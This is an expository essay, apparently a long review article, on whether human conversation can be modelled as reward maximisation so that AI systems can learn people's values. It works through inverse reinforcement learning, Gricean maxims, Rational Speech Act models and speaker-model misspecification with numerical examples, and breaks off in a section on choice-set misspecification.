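# Can conversation be modelled as reward maximisation in order to learn human values?

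## What it means to treat talk as reward maximisation

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person wants from what they say or do, so that an AI system can act on it. Researchers took up the problem because writing people's wishes into a program by hand tends to go wrong. Nate Soares warned in the abstract of an early technical report on value learning, which appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), that a very capable machine would act as programmed even where the program fitted human intentions poorly. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the alternative of having the machine learn from people. It would observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, then try to make the world better according to those preferences, asking clarifying questions along the way.

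Much of the behaviour we can observe to learn people's values is talk. Suppose a friend invites someone out on Saturday, and the guest pauses, then says "yeah, sure". An AI assistant that keeps the guest's diary has to decide whether the guest wants to go, and the answer depends on what leads people to say "yeah, sure".

### From choices to wants

The standard tool for this kind of problem is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning a program starts with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number saying how much someone wants it, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way, from observed behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to the economists' notion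 of revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. (Economists and linguists say "utility" where machine learning researchers say "reward".)

One problem with the method is that many different wants could explain the same action. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If the learner already knows that Ben hates anchovies, the better explanation is that he took the can by mistake.

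To infer reward from choices, the learner also needs a behavioural model, which states how choices depend on reward. For talk, this is a speaker model, which gives the probability of each utterance given what the speaker wants or knows. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how human behaviour depends on human preferences would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science, so any model that a learner assumes will be wrong somewhere. They call the mismatch between the model and actual behaviour misspecification, and they found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a very mild mismatch can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

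The most common behavioural model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better options more often but not always:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × r(c))

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, r(c) is the reward the person expects from it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that choice is completely random when β = 0, and that as β grows, the modelled person comes closer to always choosing the best option.

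Suppose a café customer gets a reward of 2 from tea and 1 from coffee. With β = 1, tea has a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 and coffee a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the customer orders tea 7.39/10.11 of the time, or 73%. With β = 3, the figure is 95%. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same percentages. A learner can use the same model to infer the rewards from the customer's orders. Suppose it assumes β = 1 and starts with equal probabilities that the customer favours tea by one point or coffee by one point. After one order of tea, the probability that the customer favours tea rises to 73%, and after two orders it rises to 88%.

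The options in the formula don't have to be drinks. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies it to many kinds of human feedback, including a person's description in words of what they want, by linking each thing the person could have said to the robot behaviour it stands for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same model as a popular way to connect feedback to reward, though one with critics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, caused by framing effects, loss aversion and rules of thumb, while the formula treats these departures as random. The guest's "yeah, sure" could be a systematic departure if people reliably find yes easier to say than no.

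### Two accounts of talk

The idea that speakers choose their words rationally owes most to the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he set out to treat talking as a variety of "purposive, indeed rational, behavior". He argued that people in a conversation expect one another to contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that point. He called this the Cooperative Principle and divided it into maxims: give as much information as the exchange needs, do not say what you believe to be false, be relevant, be clear. Hearers use this expectation to work out what a speaker means beyond the words. Suppose someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The hearer assumes the remark about prison has a point, perhaps that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation. *A practical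 introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model as a direct formalisation of Grice. The model's speaker is noisily rational, with a utility that rises with how well the words would inform a literal-minded listener and falls with the effort of producing them. The model's listener reasons backwards from the words to what the speaker meant, just as the café learner reasons backwards to a reward. In the guest's case, "yeah, sure" is informative partly because the guest could have said "I'd love to" and didn't.

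Conversation analysis starts from recordings. The sociologist Harvey Sacks began lecturing on conversation at the University of California, Los Angeles in 1964 and developed the field with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. Their best-known joint paper, *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), describes a turn-taking system that speakers run themselves, locally, as they talk. Sacks distrusted invented examples because, as Heritage recounts in *Conversation Analysis*, he thought they could contain only what an audience would accept as reasonable, whereas close observation reveals things nobody would have imagined. The recordings showed that turns are organised in sequences. Many come in adjacency pairs, such as question and answer, in which the first turn makes the second due. If the second doesn't come, people notice, and they may repeat themselves,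 complain, or conclude that the other person is rude or hiding something. On this view, speakers share methods for producing and recognising actions, and those methods work largely independently of anyone's personal feelings. An analyst would therefore begin by noting that "yeah, sure" comes straight after an invitation, where an answer is due and acceptance is the answer that invitations are designed to get.

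Conversation analysts call such an acceptance a "preferred response" and a refusal a "dispreferred response". Heritage is explicit that the term refers to institutionalised practices of talk, not private desires, so a guest can give the preferred response while wanting to stay at home. Here, "preference" alone will mean what a person wants, and the structural sense will always include the word "response".

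### Three claims that need separate evidence

Grice asked why talkers follow the maxims. One answer, which he called dull but adequate at a certain level, was that people learn to do so in childhood and never lose the habit. Being "enough of a rationalist", he hoped to show that the practice is also reasonable for anyone who cares about the goals of conversation, though he admitted he was uncertain whether he could. Habit and reason would produce much the same talk, so it is easy to confuse three different claims.

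The process claim is that people compute and maximise a reward when they talk. The as-if claim is that we can describe their talk as though they did this, whether or not they do. The inference claim is that a learner that assumes people maximise a reward when they talk will reach correct conclusions about what they want.

The process claim is disputed. De Font-Reaulx considers the neuroscientific evidence overwhelming that motivation in general works by computing expected value. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) rejects the need for such computations and proposes that people decide by predictive pattern completion, with preferences emerging from that process. It argues that pattern completion can explain everything that reward or utility typically explains, equivalently and more simply. If the two explanations really are equivalent, no amount of recorded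 talk will show which is right, and the as-if claim holds in either case.

Value learning doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because it needs only the inference claim. The diary assistant has to judge correctly whether Saturday's invitation is welcome. Suppose a guest answers invitations purely from habit, but the habit produces a quick yes to welcome invitations and a slow one to unwelcome ones. A learner that wrongly models this guest as a maximiser can still read the answers correctly. The process claim would not be enough even if it were true. A guest might maximise perfectly but be seeking the host's good opinion, while the learner assumes that only the evening out matters and could therefore misread the answers.

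The as-if claim, that a reward-maximising model describes people's talk well, does not establish that the rewards in the model are the right ones. Skalse and Abate explain that whether this matters depends on the model's purpose. Someone who wants a machine to imitate a person can use any reward function that helps the imitation, true or not, but someone who wants to know the person's preferences needs the inferred reward to match them. Christiano considers a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner could predict the person perfectly, but would still have to work out which actions express what the person wants and which are mistakes. Christiano regarded that problem as wide open.

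Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that a model can predict behaviour better and infer wants worse. Their proof uses abstract symbols, but its numbers carry over to the Saturday invitation. Nine people receive one. Three want to go, of whom two say yes at once and one says "yeah, sure" after a pause. Six do not want to go, of whom two say "yeah, sure" after a pause and four say no. Two speaker models compete to explain this:

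| | Prompt yes | Pause, "yeah, sure" | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to go (both models) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Does not want to go, model A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Does not want to go, model B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it makes the nine answers four times as probable as model B does. Now let the learner hear a hesitant yes, having assumed beforehand that half of all guests want to go. With model A it concludes that the chance this guest wants to go is one half. With model B it concludes one third, which is right: of the three people who hesitated, one wanted to go. Over all nine cases, model A gives the true wants a joint probability of 1/8 and model B gives them 4/27, which is higher. (The paper prints a smaller figure for model B, with one factor of 2/3 too many; the corrected figure is the one that bears the proof out.)

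The example depends on a second error. Only a third of these guests wanted to go, but the learner assumed half did. If it had known the true share, model A would have given the right answer too. Model B gives the right answer because its mistake about how people talk happens to cancel the learner's mistake about how common reluctance is. The proof shows that improving one of a learner's assumptions can make its conclusion worse while another assumption is still wrong, and with real people at least one usually is wrong. This is not a reason to prefer bad models.

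The learner's conclusion from "yeah, sure" depends on how much likelier the words are from someone who wants to go than from someone who doesn't. A model that set both probabilities at half their true values would predict the words badly but draw the same conclusion from them as an accurate model, because the ratio would be unchanged. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) claims that if noisy rationality cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, inferring the correct reward from behaviour will be impossible. This is a sensible warning but too strong a claim, because a model that predicts badly can still infer well.

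Milli and Dragan also used human data from an earlier experiment, in which sixty people moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player two points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for points. Others had a reason to teach, because they knew that a learner would study their moves and earn them a bonus. Milli and Dragan compared a robot that treated every move as an attempt to score points with one that treated the moves as teaching. The teaching model predicted the teachers' moves better, but the robot that used it was slightly worse at working out which colours were safe. This was true even when people were teaching, though in that case the difference was not statistically significant. A mixture of the two models predicted the moves better still but did not make the robot more accurate. Talk might behave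 differently from moves on a grid, but the teachers were choosing their moves partly to inform someone, and the teaching model, like the RSA speaker, favours whatever would lead a literal-minded observer to the truth.

A similar gap appears in recent work with neural networks. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) compares models that learn to predict the choices of simulated agents whose dependence on reward is known. When reward strongly influenced the choices, neural models predicted them better than a simpler symbolic model did, but captured less faithfully how choices respond when the rewards change. The comparison uses one fitted language model, and at lower reward weights the symbolic model could itself be a poor approximation.

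### Wanting the evening and wanting to say yes

A speaker can gain both the outcome under discussion, here an evening out on Saturday, and something from the exchange itself, such as being understood or liked. The second kind of gain is called conversational utility. Grice recognised this distinction. He observed that two people mending a car share an immediate aim, though each may want the car in order to drive off and leave the other stranded. In a chat over the garden wall, the shared aim may be only to take an interest, for the time being, in whatever interests the other person. A learner who knows that someone is cooperating in a conversation can therefore infer rather little about what that person wants from the world.

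Formal models differ in whether the speaker's utility depends on the listener's beliefs or actions. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) contrasts a speaker who wants the listener to have accurate beliefs with one who cares about what the listener will then do. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) models a speaker who balances getting the right action now against describing their wants in general, so that the listener can choose well later. Neither of these last two aims includes sparing the listener's feelings. Grice mentioned "Be polite" as a maxim people normally observe, but he kept it separate from the conversational maxims, and the Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework adds politeness as an extension of its basic model.

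A reward function records how much a person wants something but not why. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine only to avoid the flu. A learner might conclude that she finds vaccination itself rewarding, and so miss what she cares about. Similarly, the guest may say "Yeah, sure" for the sake of the friendship. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that researchers generally do not tie rewards inferred from human feedback to any specific human value.

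Suppose, for illustration, that the guest mildly prefers staying in, so that going out is worth −1 and staying home 0. Suppose also that refusing a friend to their face has a conversational utility of −3 and accepting has 0. Saying yes then totals −1 and saying no totals −3, so with β = 1 the guest accepts 88% of such invitations. A learner that counts only the outcomes will conclude that the guest values going out 2 points above staying in, when the guest actually values it 1 point below. More acceptances at the same rate will make the learner more confident in this error. Adding a term for the disutility of refusing helps if the learner knows how large it is. The learner cannot infer this from acceptances alone, because a guest who values the evening at 2 and doesn't mind refusing would say yes exactly as often.

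## How formal pragmatics models the speaker as a utility maximiser

Formal pragmatics is the part of linguistics that uses mathematics to describe how people convey more than the literal meaning of their words. Most of its speaker models are based on Grice's maxims, which describe a cooperative speaker's aims without quantifying them. Game theory provided a way to quantify them, and the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model draws on both.

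### From maxims to games

Grice grouped his maxims into four categories and gave each a parallel in practical cooperation, such as helping someone mend a car or bake a cake.

| Category | Maxims | Parallel outside talk |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more | Passing four screws when the other person needs four |
| Quality | Do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for | Passing sugar for the cake, not salt |
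| Relation | Be relevant | Not passing a good book to someone who is mixing ingredients |
| Manner | Avoid obscurity and ambiguity; be brief and orderly | Making it clear what you are doing, and doing it promptly |

Speakers cannot always follow every maxim at once. In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives because he would like to visit. His companion answers, "Somewhere in the South of France," which is less than he needs. If he assumes she is cooperating, he can conclude that she doesn't know which town it is, since naming one would have meant speaking without adequate evidence. Speakers can also break a maxim openly. A teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher obviously knows more, so the reader concludes that the teacher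 thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy. In both cases the hearer notices something the speaker could have said but didn't, and looks for a belief that would explain the choice.

Grice thought that people judge a falsehood more harshly than a long-winded sentence, but he offered no way to calculate what a speaker will do when two maxims conflict. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2014), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, treat this as a general weakness of Gricean theories. People communicate successfully, so they must share some way of settling such conflicts, but these theories don't specify what it is.

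In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis took a different approach to communication, based on coordination. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), which describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, gives the example of greetings. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek. Any of these works as long as everyone does the same, and a convention is a regular pattern of behaviour that solves this kind of coordination problem.

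Lewis applied the idea to meaning with signalling games. A sender who knows the state of the world chooses a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players want the receiver to choose it. Suppose a traveller is eating with a host whose language he doesn't speak, and can leave his spoon in the bowl or beside it. If he leaves it in the bowl only when he wants more, and the host refills the bowl only when he sees it there, both get what they want. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither could do better by changing only his own behaviour. The opposite code would work just as well. But there is also an equilibrium in which the spoon communicates nothing, because the traveller always leaves it in the bowl and the host ignores it and serves whatever guests usually want.

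Game theory by itself therefore doesn't predict that people will understand each other. Bergen and colleagues describe several attempts to explain why they do. Prashant Parikh proposed that people settle on the efficient code because it stands out, but his account gives no independent reason why it stands out. Others showed that efficient codes can evolve over many rounds, but people often settle on one in a single exchange. A third approach, "iterated best response", starts with a listener who takes words literally. The speaker chooses the best words for that listener, a more sophisticated listener interprets the words with that speaker in mind, and so on. *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model* (Monroe and Potts, 2015) describes RSA as a descendant of Lewis's signalling systems that draws on these iterated models. RSA keeps the literal starting point and the back-and-forth reasoning,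 but its speaker is noisily rational.

Lewis's players have exactly the same interests, so his games don't cover a traveller who has had enough but would hate to offend his host. The basic RSA model doesn't cover him either.

### The three equations

The basic model has a literal listener L0, a speaker S1 and a pragmatic listener L1. In the form that Scontras and colleagues give, with s for the state of the world and u for the utterance, they are:

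L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)

S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(s | u) − C(u)])

L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

P(s) is the probability of the state before anyone spoke, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The literal listener discards the states in which the utterance is false. The speaker's utility, shown in square brackets, is the log of the probability that the literal listener gives to the true state, minus C(u), the effort of producing the utterance. The rationality parameter α plays the same role as β did for the café customer. The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the state from the words, weighting each state by how likely the speaker would have been to choose those words in it.

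The logarithm makes the utility of a false sentence minus infinity, so this speaker never says one. When costs are zero, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and the speaker chooses each utterance with probability proportional to L0(s | u) raised to the power α.

The standard example is the inference from "some" to "not all". A teacher tells a colleague that some of the students passed. Either all of them passed or some but not all did, and the colleague initially considers these two states equally likely. The teacher can say only "some" or "all", and the model penalises neither. "Some" is literally true in both states, so a literal listener who hears it gives each state a probability of 1/2. "All" is true only if everyone passed, so a literal listener who hears it is certain that everyone did.

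| | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| If all passed: weight of "all" | 1 | 1 |
| If all passed: weight of "some" | 1/2 | (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 |
| If all passed: chance that the speaker says "some" | 1/3 | 1/17 |
| If not all passed: chance that the speaker says "some" | 1 | 1 |
| Listener's probability of "not all" on hearing "some" | 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4 | 1 / (1 + 1/17) = 17/18 |

The colleague becomes 75% sure that someone failed when α = 1, and 94% sure when α = 4. The starting probabilities cancel out in the last row because they are equal.

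Part of this inference comes from the teacher's truthfulness alone. As α approaches zero, the teacher comes closer to choosing at random among true sentences. The colleague's probability would still rise from 1/2 to 2/3, because a teacher choosing at random would say "all" half the time if everyone had passed. The rest of the increase comes from the teacher's preference for the more informative sentence.

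Prior expectations also matter. Suppose the colleague had been 90% sure that everyone passed, while the teacher, with α = 1, still spoke as if to a listener with no expectations. Hearing "some" would then raise the colleague's probability that someone failed from 10% to 25%, so the colleague would draw the inference but still think that everyone probably passed.

Scontras and colleagues show how the speaker equation corresponds to Grice's maxims. With equal priors, the probability of choosing an utterance is proportional to the product of its truth, its informativeness raised to the power α, and its economy raised to the power α. These correspond to Quality, Quantity and Manner. Truth is unaffected by α, which fits Grice's view that Quality has a special status. The equation also specifies the trade-off between informativeness and economy. An utterance with one more unit of cost has higher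 utility if it multiplies the literal listener's probability of the true state by more than e, about 2.7. Relevance has no term in the basic equation, and enters only through the modeller's choice of which states to distinguish.

The basic speaker knows the state for certain. For a speaker who doesn't, the model replaces the log probability with a measure of how far the listener's beliefs would be from the speaker's own:

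U(u) = −KL(speaker's beliefs ‖ listener's beliefs after u) − C(u)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of beliefs match and grows as they differ more. When the speaker is certain, this reduces to the earlier formula. Using this divergence lets the model handle a speaker who has seen John's plate covered in pizza crumbs but has not seen the box, and says that he ate some of the pizza. The listener then has less reason to conclude that John left any, because the speaker could not have known whether he had eaten it all.

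Scontras and colleagues present RSA as a description of the problem that language users solve, without committing to how the mind solves it. RSA modellers can therefore defend it as the claim that people talk as if they were maximising utility.

### What else a speaker may want

Grice admitted that he had written his maxims as though the purpose of talk were to exchange information efficiently. He thought this too narrow and wanted the scheme to cover influencing what other people do. RSA modellers have widened the scheme by changing the utility in the speaker equation.

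One change to the model is to let the speaker care about a particular question, which linguists call the question under discussion. The speaker's utility then depends only on whether the listener gets the right answer to that question. This explains some exaggeration. Suppose someone complains that a coffee cost a million dollars. The basic speaker could never say this, because it is false. But if the question is how the speaker feels about the price, it is an excellent answer, because a literal listener who believed it would be almost certain that the speaker was annoyed. The pragmatic listener knows that no coffee costs a million dollars, so it considers which question the speaker could have been answering. It concludes that the speaker is most likely annoyed and paid somewhat more than usual, perhaps seven dollars instead of three.

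Another change is to let the speaker care about what the listener will do, as in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*. In its general form, the utility is:

U(u; s) = Σₐ P(a | u) × R(a, s) − C(u)

P(a | u) is the probability that the listener takes action a after hearing u, and R(a, s) is the reward of that action in the true state. Because the speaker model includes a reward function, a listener can try to infer the rewards from the speaker's words. But the formula doesn't reward truth. Suppose a woman knows her train leaves at 9:10 and her friend is always ten minutes late. If she tells him it leaves at 9:00, her statement is false, but it gets him on the train. A listener who treats her words as a report of the timetable will get the departure time wrong, while one who considers what she wanted her friend to do will learn that she wants him to catch the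 train.

Politeness requires a different addition. Erica Yoon and colleagues proposed the following model in 2016, which Scontras and colleagues set out:

U(u; s) = x × log L0(s | u) + (1 − x) × E[V] − C(u)

V is how much the listener would value each state, and E[V] is the average of V under a literal listener's beliefs after hearing u. A speaker with x = 1 cares only about informing, and one with x = 0 cares only about leaving the listener with a pleasant belief. The model formalises part of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, in which cooperative speakers try to protect people's self-image, or "face".

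The pragmatic listener now has two things to work out, the state of the world and the weight x:

L1(s, x | u) ∝ P(s) × P(x) × S1(u | s, x)

Suppose a host has served fish and a learner wants to know whether the guest liked it. The guest can say "it was delicious" or "it wasn't for me". We treat the meanings of these phrases as graded, which RSA also allows, because if words were strictly true or false, a white lie would have a utility of minus infinity for any guest who put some weight on informing, and such a guest could never tell one. A literal listener takes "delicious" as 90% likely to mean that the guest liked the fish, and "wasn't for me" as 90% likely to mean the reverse. The host would value the guest's liking it at 2 and disliking it at 0. Half of all guests are frank (x = 1) and half are kind (x = 0). With α = 1 and no costs, the guests speak as follows.

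| | Says "delicious" if they liked it | Says "delicious" if they disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Frank guest | 90% | 10% |
| Kind guest | 83% | 83% |

If the learner starts with even odds that the guest liked the fish, "delicious" raises that probability to only 65%, while "It wasn't for me" raises the probability that the guest disliked it to 80%. The complaint is better evidence because kind guests rarely complain. A learner that assumed every guest was frank would be 90% confident in both cases, so after hearing "delicious" it would be far too ready to serve the fish again.

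The words are also evidence about the guest. After hearing "delicious", the learner puts the probability that this guest is one of the kind ones at 62%. If the learner has also seen the guest hiding the fish under a lettuce leaf, and so knows that the fish was a failure, the probability rises to 89%. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in their own model, which can infer the speaker's likely goals from the true state and the words, or the likely state from the goals and the words. Other researchers use this kind of reasoning to explain wider judgements of character. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a speaker who uses an approximate number. That speaker can seem better or worse depending on what else they could have said and on the knowledge or motive that best explains the choice.

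People know that others judge them in this way, and may choose their words accordingly. In 2020 Yoon and colleagues added a third term to the utility for speakers who want to appear both honest and kind. This term is the log of the probability that the pragmatic listener, L1, assigns to the mixture of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be known for. The speaker must then reason about L1, who is reasoning about a simpler speaker. In the fish example, "delicious" makes the guest look kind and "it wasn't for me" makes them look honest. A guest who wants to seem both has a reason to say something less direct, such as "it wasn't bad".

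This guest's words now depend on whether they liked the fish, which is a preference about food, and on three parts of their conversational utility: how much they want to inform the host, how much they want to please the host, and how they want to look.

### What the recursion maximises

The reasoning can continue past L1. A second speaker can choose words for L1, a second pragmatic listener can interpret that speaker, and so on. In the "some" example with α = 1, the listener's probability of "not all" rises from 3/4 to 5/6 and then to 7/8. Several researchers had conjectured that more rounds would always raise expected utility, the average utility the speaker obtains.

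Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that this is false. They showed that each round increases, or at least never lowers, a different quantity:

G = H(U | M) + α × E[utility]

H(U | M) is the entropy of the speaker's choice of utterance given the meaning. It is high when the speaker chooses almost at random and zero when the speaker always uses the same utterance for a given meaning. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret low entropy as high effort, since the speaker has to select words precisely. On this interpretation, the speaker in RSA trades off expected utility against communicative effort, and α sets the weight given to utility.

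The speaker and the listener take turns improving G. The listener's updates never lower expected utility, because the entropy term depends only on the speaker. The speaker's updates can lower expected utility if they save enough effort.

A small example shows this. There are two meanings and two words, with equal probabilities and no costs. Each word fits its own meaning loosely, and a literal listener assigns the intended meaning a probability of 80%. With α = 2, the speaker chooses the better word 94% of the time in the first round and 99.6% in the second. With α = 0.5, the figures are 67%, 59% and 54% in the first three rounds, approaching 50%. Expected utility with α = 0.5 is −0.64 after the first round. The second speaker lowers it to −0.69 and the second listener raises it only to −0.68, even though G rises at every step.

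The change of direction happens at α = 1. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved this for a simple case with equally likely meanings, no costs, as many utterances as meanings, and no utterance that is strictly false of any meaning. Below 1, the best solution under G is to speak at random, and above 1 it is a perfect code with one utterance for each meaning. Strict truth conditions prevent fully random speech because they rule out some utterances.

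People don't find it easy to talk at random, so it may seem odd to count random speech as effortless. Zaslavsky and colleagues also offer a variant that measures effort by how many bits of information the utterances carry about the meanings. The ideal speakers in the two versions can behave very differently. Suppose a speaker has to identify one of three faces and can use words such as "hat" and "glasses", or "friend", which fits all three. With α = 0.5, the ideal RSA speaker uses all the words almost evenly, while the ideal speaker in the variant always says "friend". Yet the two models fitted people's answers in one reference game about equally well, so we can't tell from those data which kind of effort, if either, people save.

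The RSA speaker maximises a sum that includes a reward for randomness, not utility alone. It doesn't always choose the utterance with the highest utility, and more reasoning can leave it with less utility on average. Anyone who follows the noisy-rationality formula, including the café customer, also maximises such a sum.

Almost any speaker also counts as a maximiser in this sense. If a speaker has some chance of choosing each available utterance in each state, even purely out of habit, we can define the utility of an utterance as the log of the probability that the speaker chooses it in that state. With α set to 1, the formula then reproduces the speaker's behaviour exactly. RSA makes testable predictions because it restricts the utility in advance, for example by tying it to what a literal listener would believe.

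### What the modeller has to supply

The equations need a list of things the speaker could have said, which Bergen and colleagues choose case by case, as they note most work in pragmatics does. Suppose the teacher could also have said "some but not all", at no cost. With α = 1, the teacher would say "some" a third of the time in either state, and the colleague would learn nothing from hearing it. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Bergen and colleagues solve it by giving the longer phrase a higher cost. If that cost is one unit, the probability of "not all" after "some" rises to 63%, still well below the 75% from the shorter list.

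Some researchers now generate the list of alternatives automatically. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) used language models to propose and judge alternatives, and explicit rules to make the final choice. The proposals suited pragmatic modelling well, but the judgements were less reliable for theoretical measures than for everyday intuitions. Generating alternatives automatically makes it practical to model open-ended talk, but a plausible list may still differ from the options the speaker considered, and may leave out options that aren't words. For example, a guest's pause before "yeah, sure" can affect the inference only if the modeller treats the pause as part of what the guest chose.

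Costs raise similar difficulties. Modellers often measure cost by the length of an utterance, but people may also favour a phrase because it comes to mind first. Scontras and colleagues point out that the two should be modelled differently, because a more rational speaker tries harder to save effort but has no reason to rely more on whatever comes to mind first. When the rationality parameter α is 4, one extra unit of cost makes a phrase about 55 times less likely, other things being equal, while a phrase that comes to mind e times less easily is still only about 2.7 times less likely. When α is 1, the two explanations give identical predictions, so if guests rarely say "I'd rather not", a modeller cannot tell from that whether they find it costly or seldom think of it.

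The speaker's penalty for longer utterances also fails to explain everything that long-winded wording conveys. Grice imagined a reviewer who writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of a song, instead of writing that she sang it. Readers conclude that the performance was dreadful. Bergen and colleagues show that the basic RSA model cannot derive such inferences. If two phrases have the same literal meaning, the speaker avoids the longer one equally in every state, so the listener learns nothing more from it than from the shorter one. They fix this by making the speaker and listener uncertain about exactly what the phrases mean.

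Real speakers also say more than the model predicts. Monroe and Potts give the example of someone who picks out "the man with the long beard and sweater" when the beard alone would do. They learn the word meanings and speakers' habits from recorded descriptions, so their model reproduces any departures from rational choice in the data. It predicts people's descriptions better than the standard model does, but its learned weights no longer show whether speakers choose a phrase for what they gain from it or out of habit.

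The modeller's largest choice is the utility function. Pragmatics researchers often hold cost constant to study how well words communicate. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) instead treats the alternatives as equally effective, so that only cost decides between them. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) replaces literal truth with a rule for which speech acts a speaker may perform in each state. A forbidden utterance gets a utility of minus infinity, so no reward in that model could outweigh the norm, though a modeller could instead assign a finite penalty.

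*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) restates the RSA speaker with a cost that rises with utterance length. It acknowledges that this cost trades off against what the person wants to achieve by speaking, but its objective does not represent that goal. Omitting the goal is a reasonable simplification for studying how people choose their words, but a value learner cannot omit it because its task is to infer what the person wants to achieve.

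## What can be inferred about a speaker's reward, in theory

In the simplest speaker model that includes the speaker's goal, the speaker values an utterance by its effects. Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed this model in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* for robots that learn from human feedback.

### Utterances as choices

The model has two parts. The option set, C, contains everything the person could have done. The grounding function, ψ, links each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, or to several behaviours with a probability for each. The person then chooses by the noisy-rationality formula, with the reward of an option equal to the average reward of the behaviours it stands for:

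P(c | r, C) = exp(β × E[r(ξ)]) / Σ exp(β × E[r(ξ′)])

Here ξ is a behaviour drawn from ψ(c), and the sum runs over every option c′ in C, with ξ′ drawn from ψ(c′).

Most signals have no reward of their own, so the model needs a grounding function that maps each signal to robot behaviour. Suppose someone switches off a robot when they could have done nothing. Doing nothing stands for the robot doing whatever it was about to do, and pressing the switch stands for the robot staying where it is from then on. The robot can infer that the person wanted it to stop. The same reasoning covers behaviour that nobody meant as a signal. If a carpet beside a paved path is still pristine, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

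For an instruction, the option set is the instructions the person might have given. The grounding function maps each instruction to all the behaviours that fit it, usually with equal probability. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but the robot can take into account that a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Jeon, Milli and Dragan describe the resulting model as equivalent to the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. More exactly, it matches the version of RSA in which the speaker cares about what the listener will do, because the utility is an average reward rather than the log probability of the true state.

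Suppose a user tells a diary assistant to "book something" for Saturday, when they could also have said "book dinner", "book the cinema" or "leave it empty". "Book something" stands for dinner or the cinema with equal probability. The user either values dinner at 2 and the cinema at 0, or values both at 2, and the assistant initially assigns equal probability to these two cases. Leaving Saturday empty is worth 0 in both. With β = 1, a user who wants only dinner says "book something" 22% of the time, and a user who would enjoy either says it 32% of the time. Hearing it raises the probability that the user would enjoy either from 50% to 59%. If the only options had been "book something" and "leave it empty", the probability would have risen to just 55%, because a user who wanted only dinner could not have asked for it.

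For the guest who pauses and says "yeah, sure", the option set might contain that hesitant answer, "I'd love to", and "sorry, I can't". The obvious grounding function maps each answer to what happens on Saturday. "I'd love to" and the hesitant "yeah, sure" lead to the same evening out, so they have the same reward whatever the guest wants. The model therefore gives them equal probabilities, and the learner draws the same conclusion from either. For the hesitation to count as evidence, the modeller has to include the conversation itself among the outcomes and specify how the guest's conversational utility differs between the two answers.

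### When the learner has the wrong options

The learner has to assume which options a person chose from, and *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when that assumption is wrong. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy design caught their eye, and never notices the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging and don't mind paying more for fewer peanuts.

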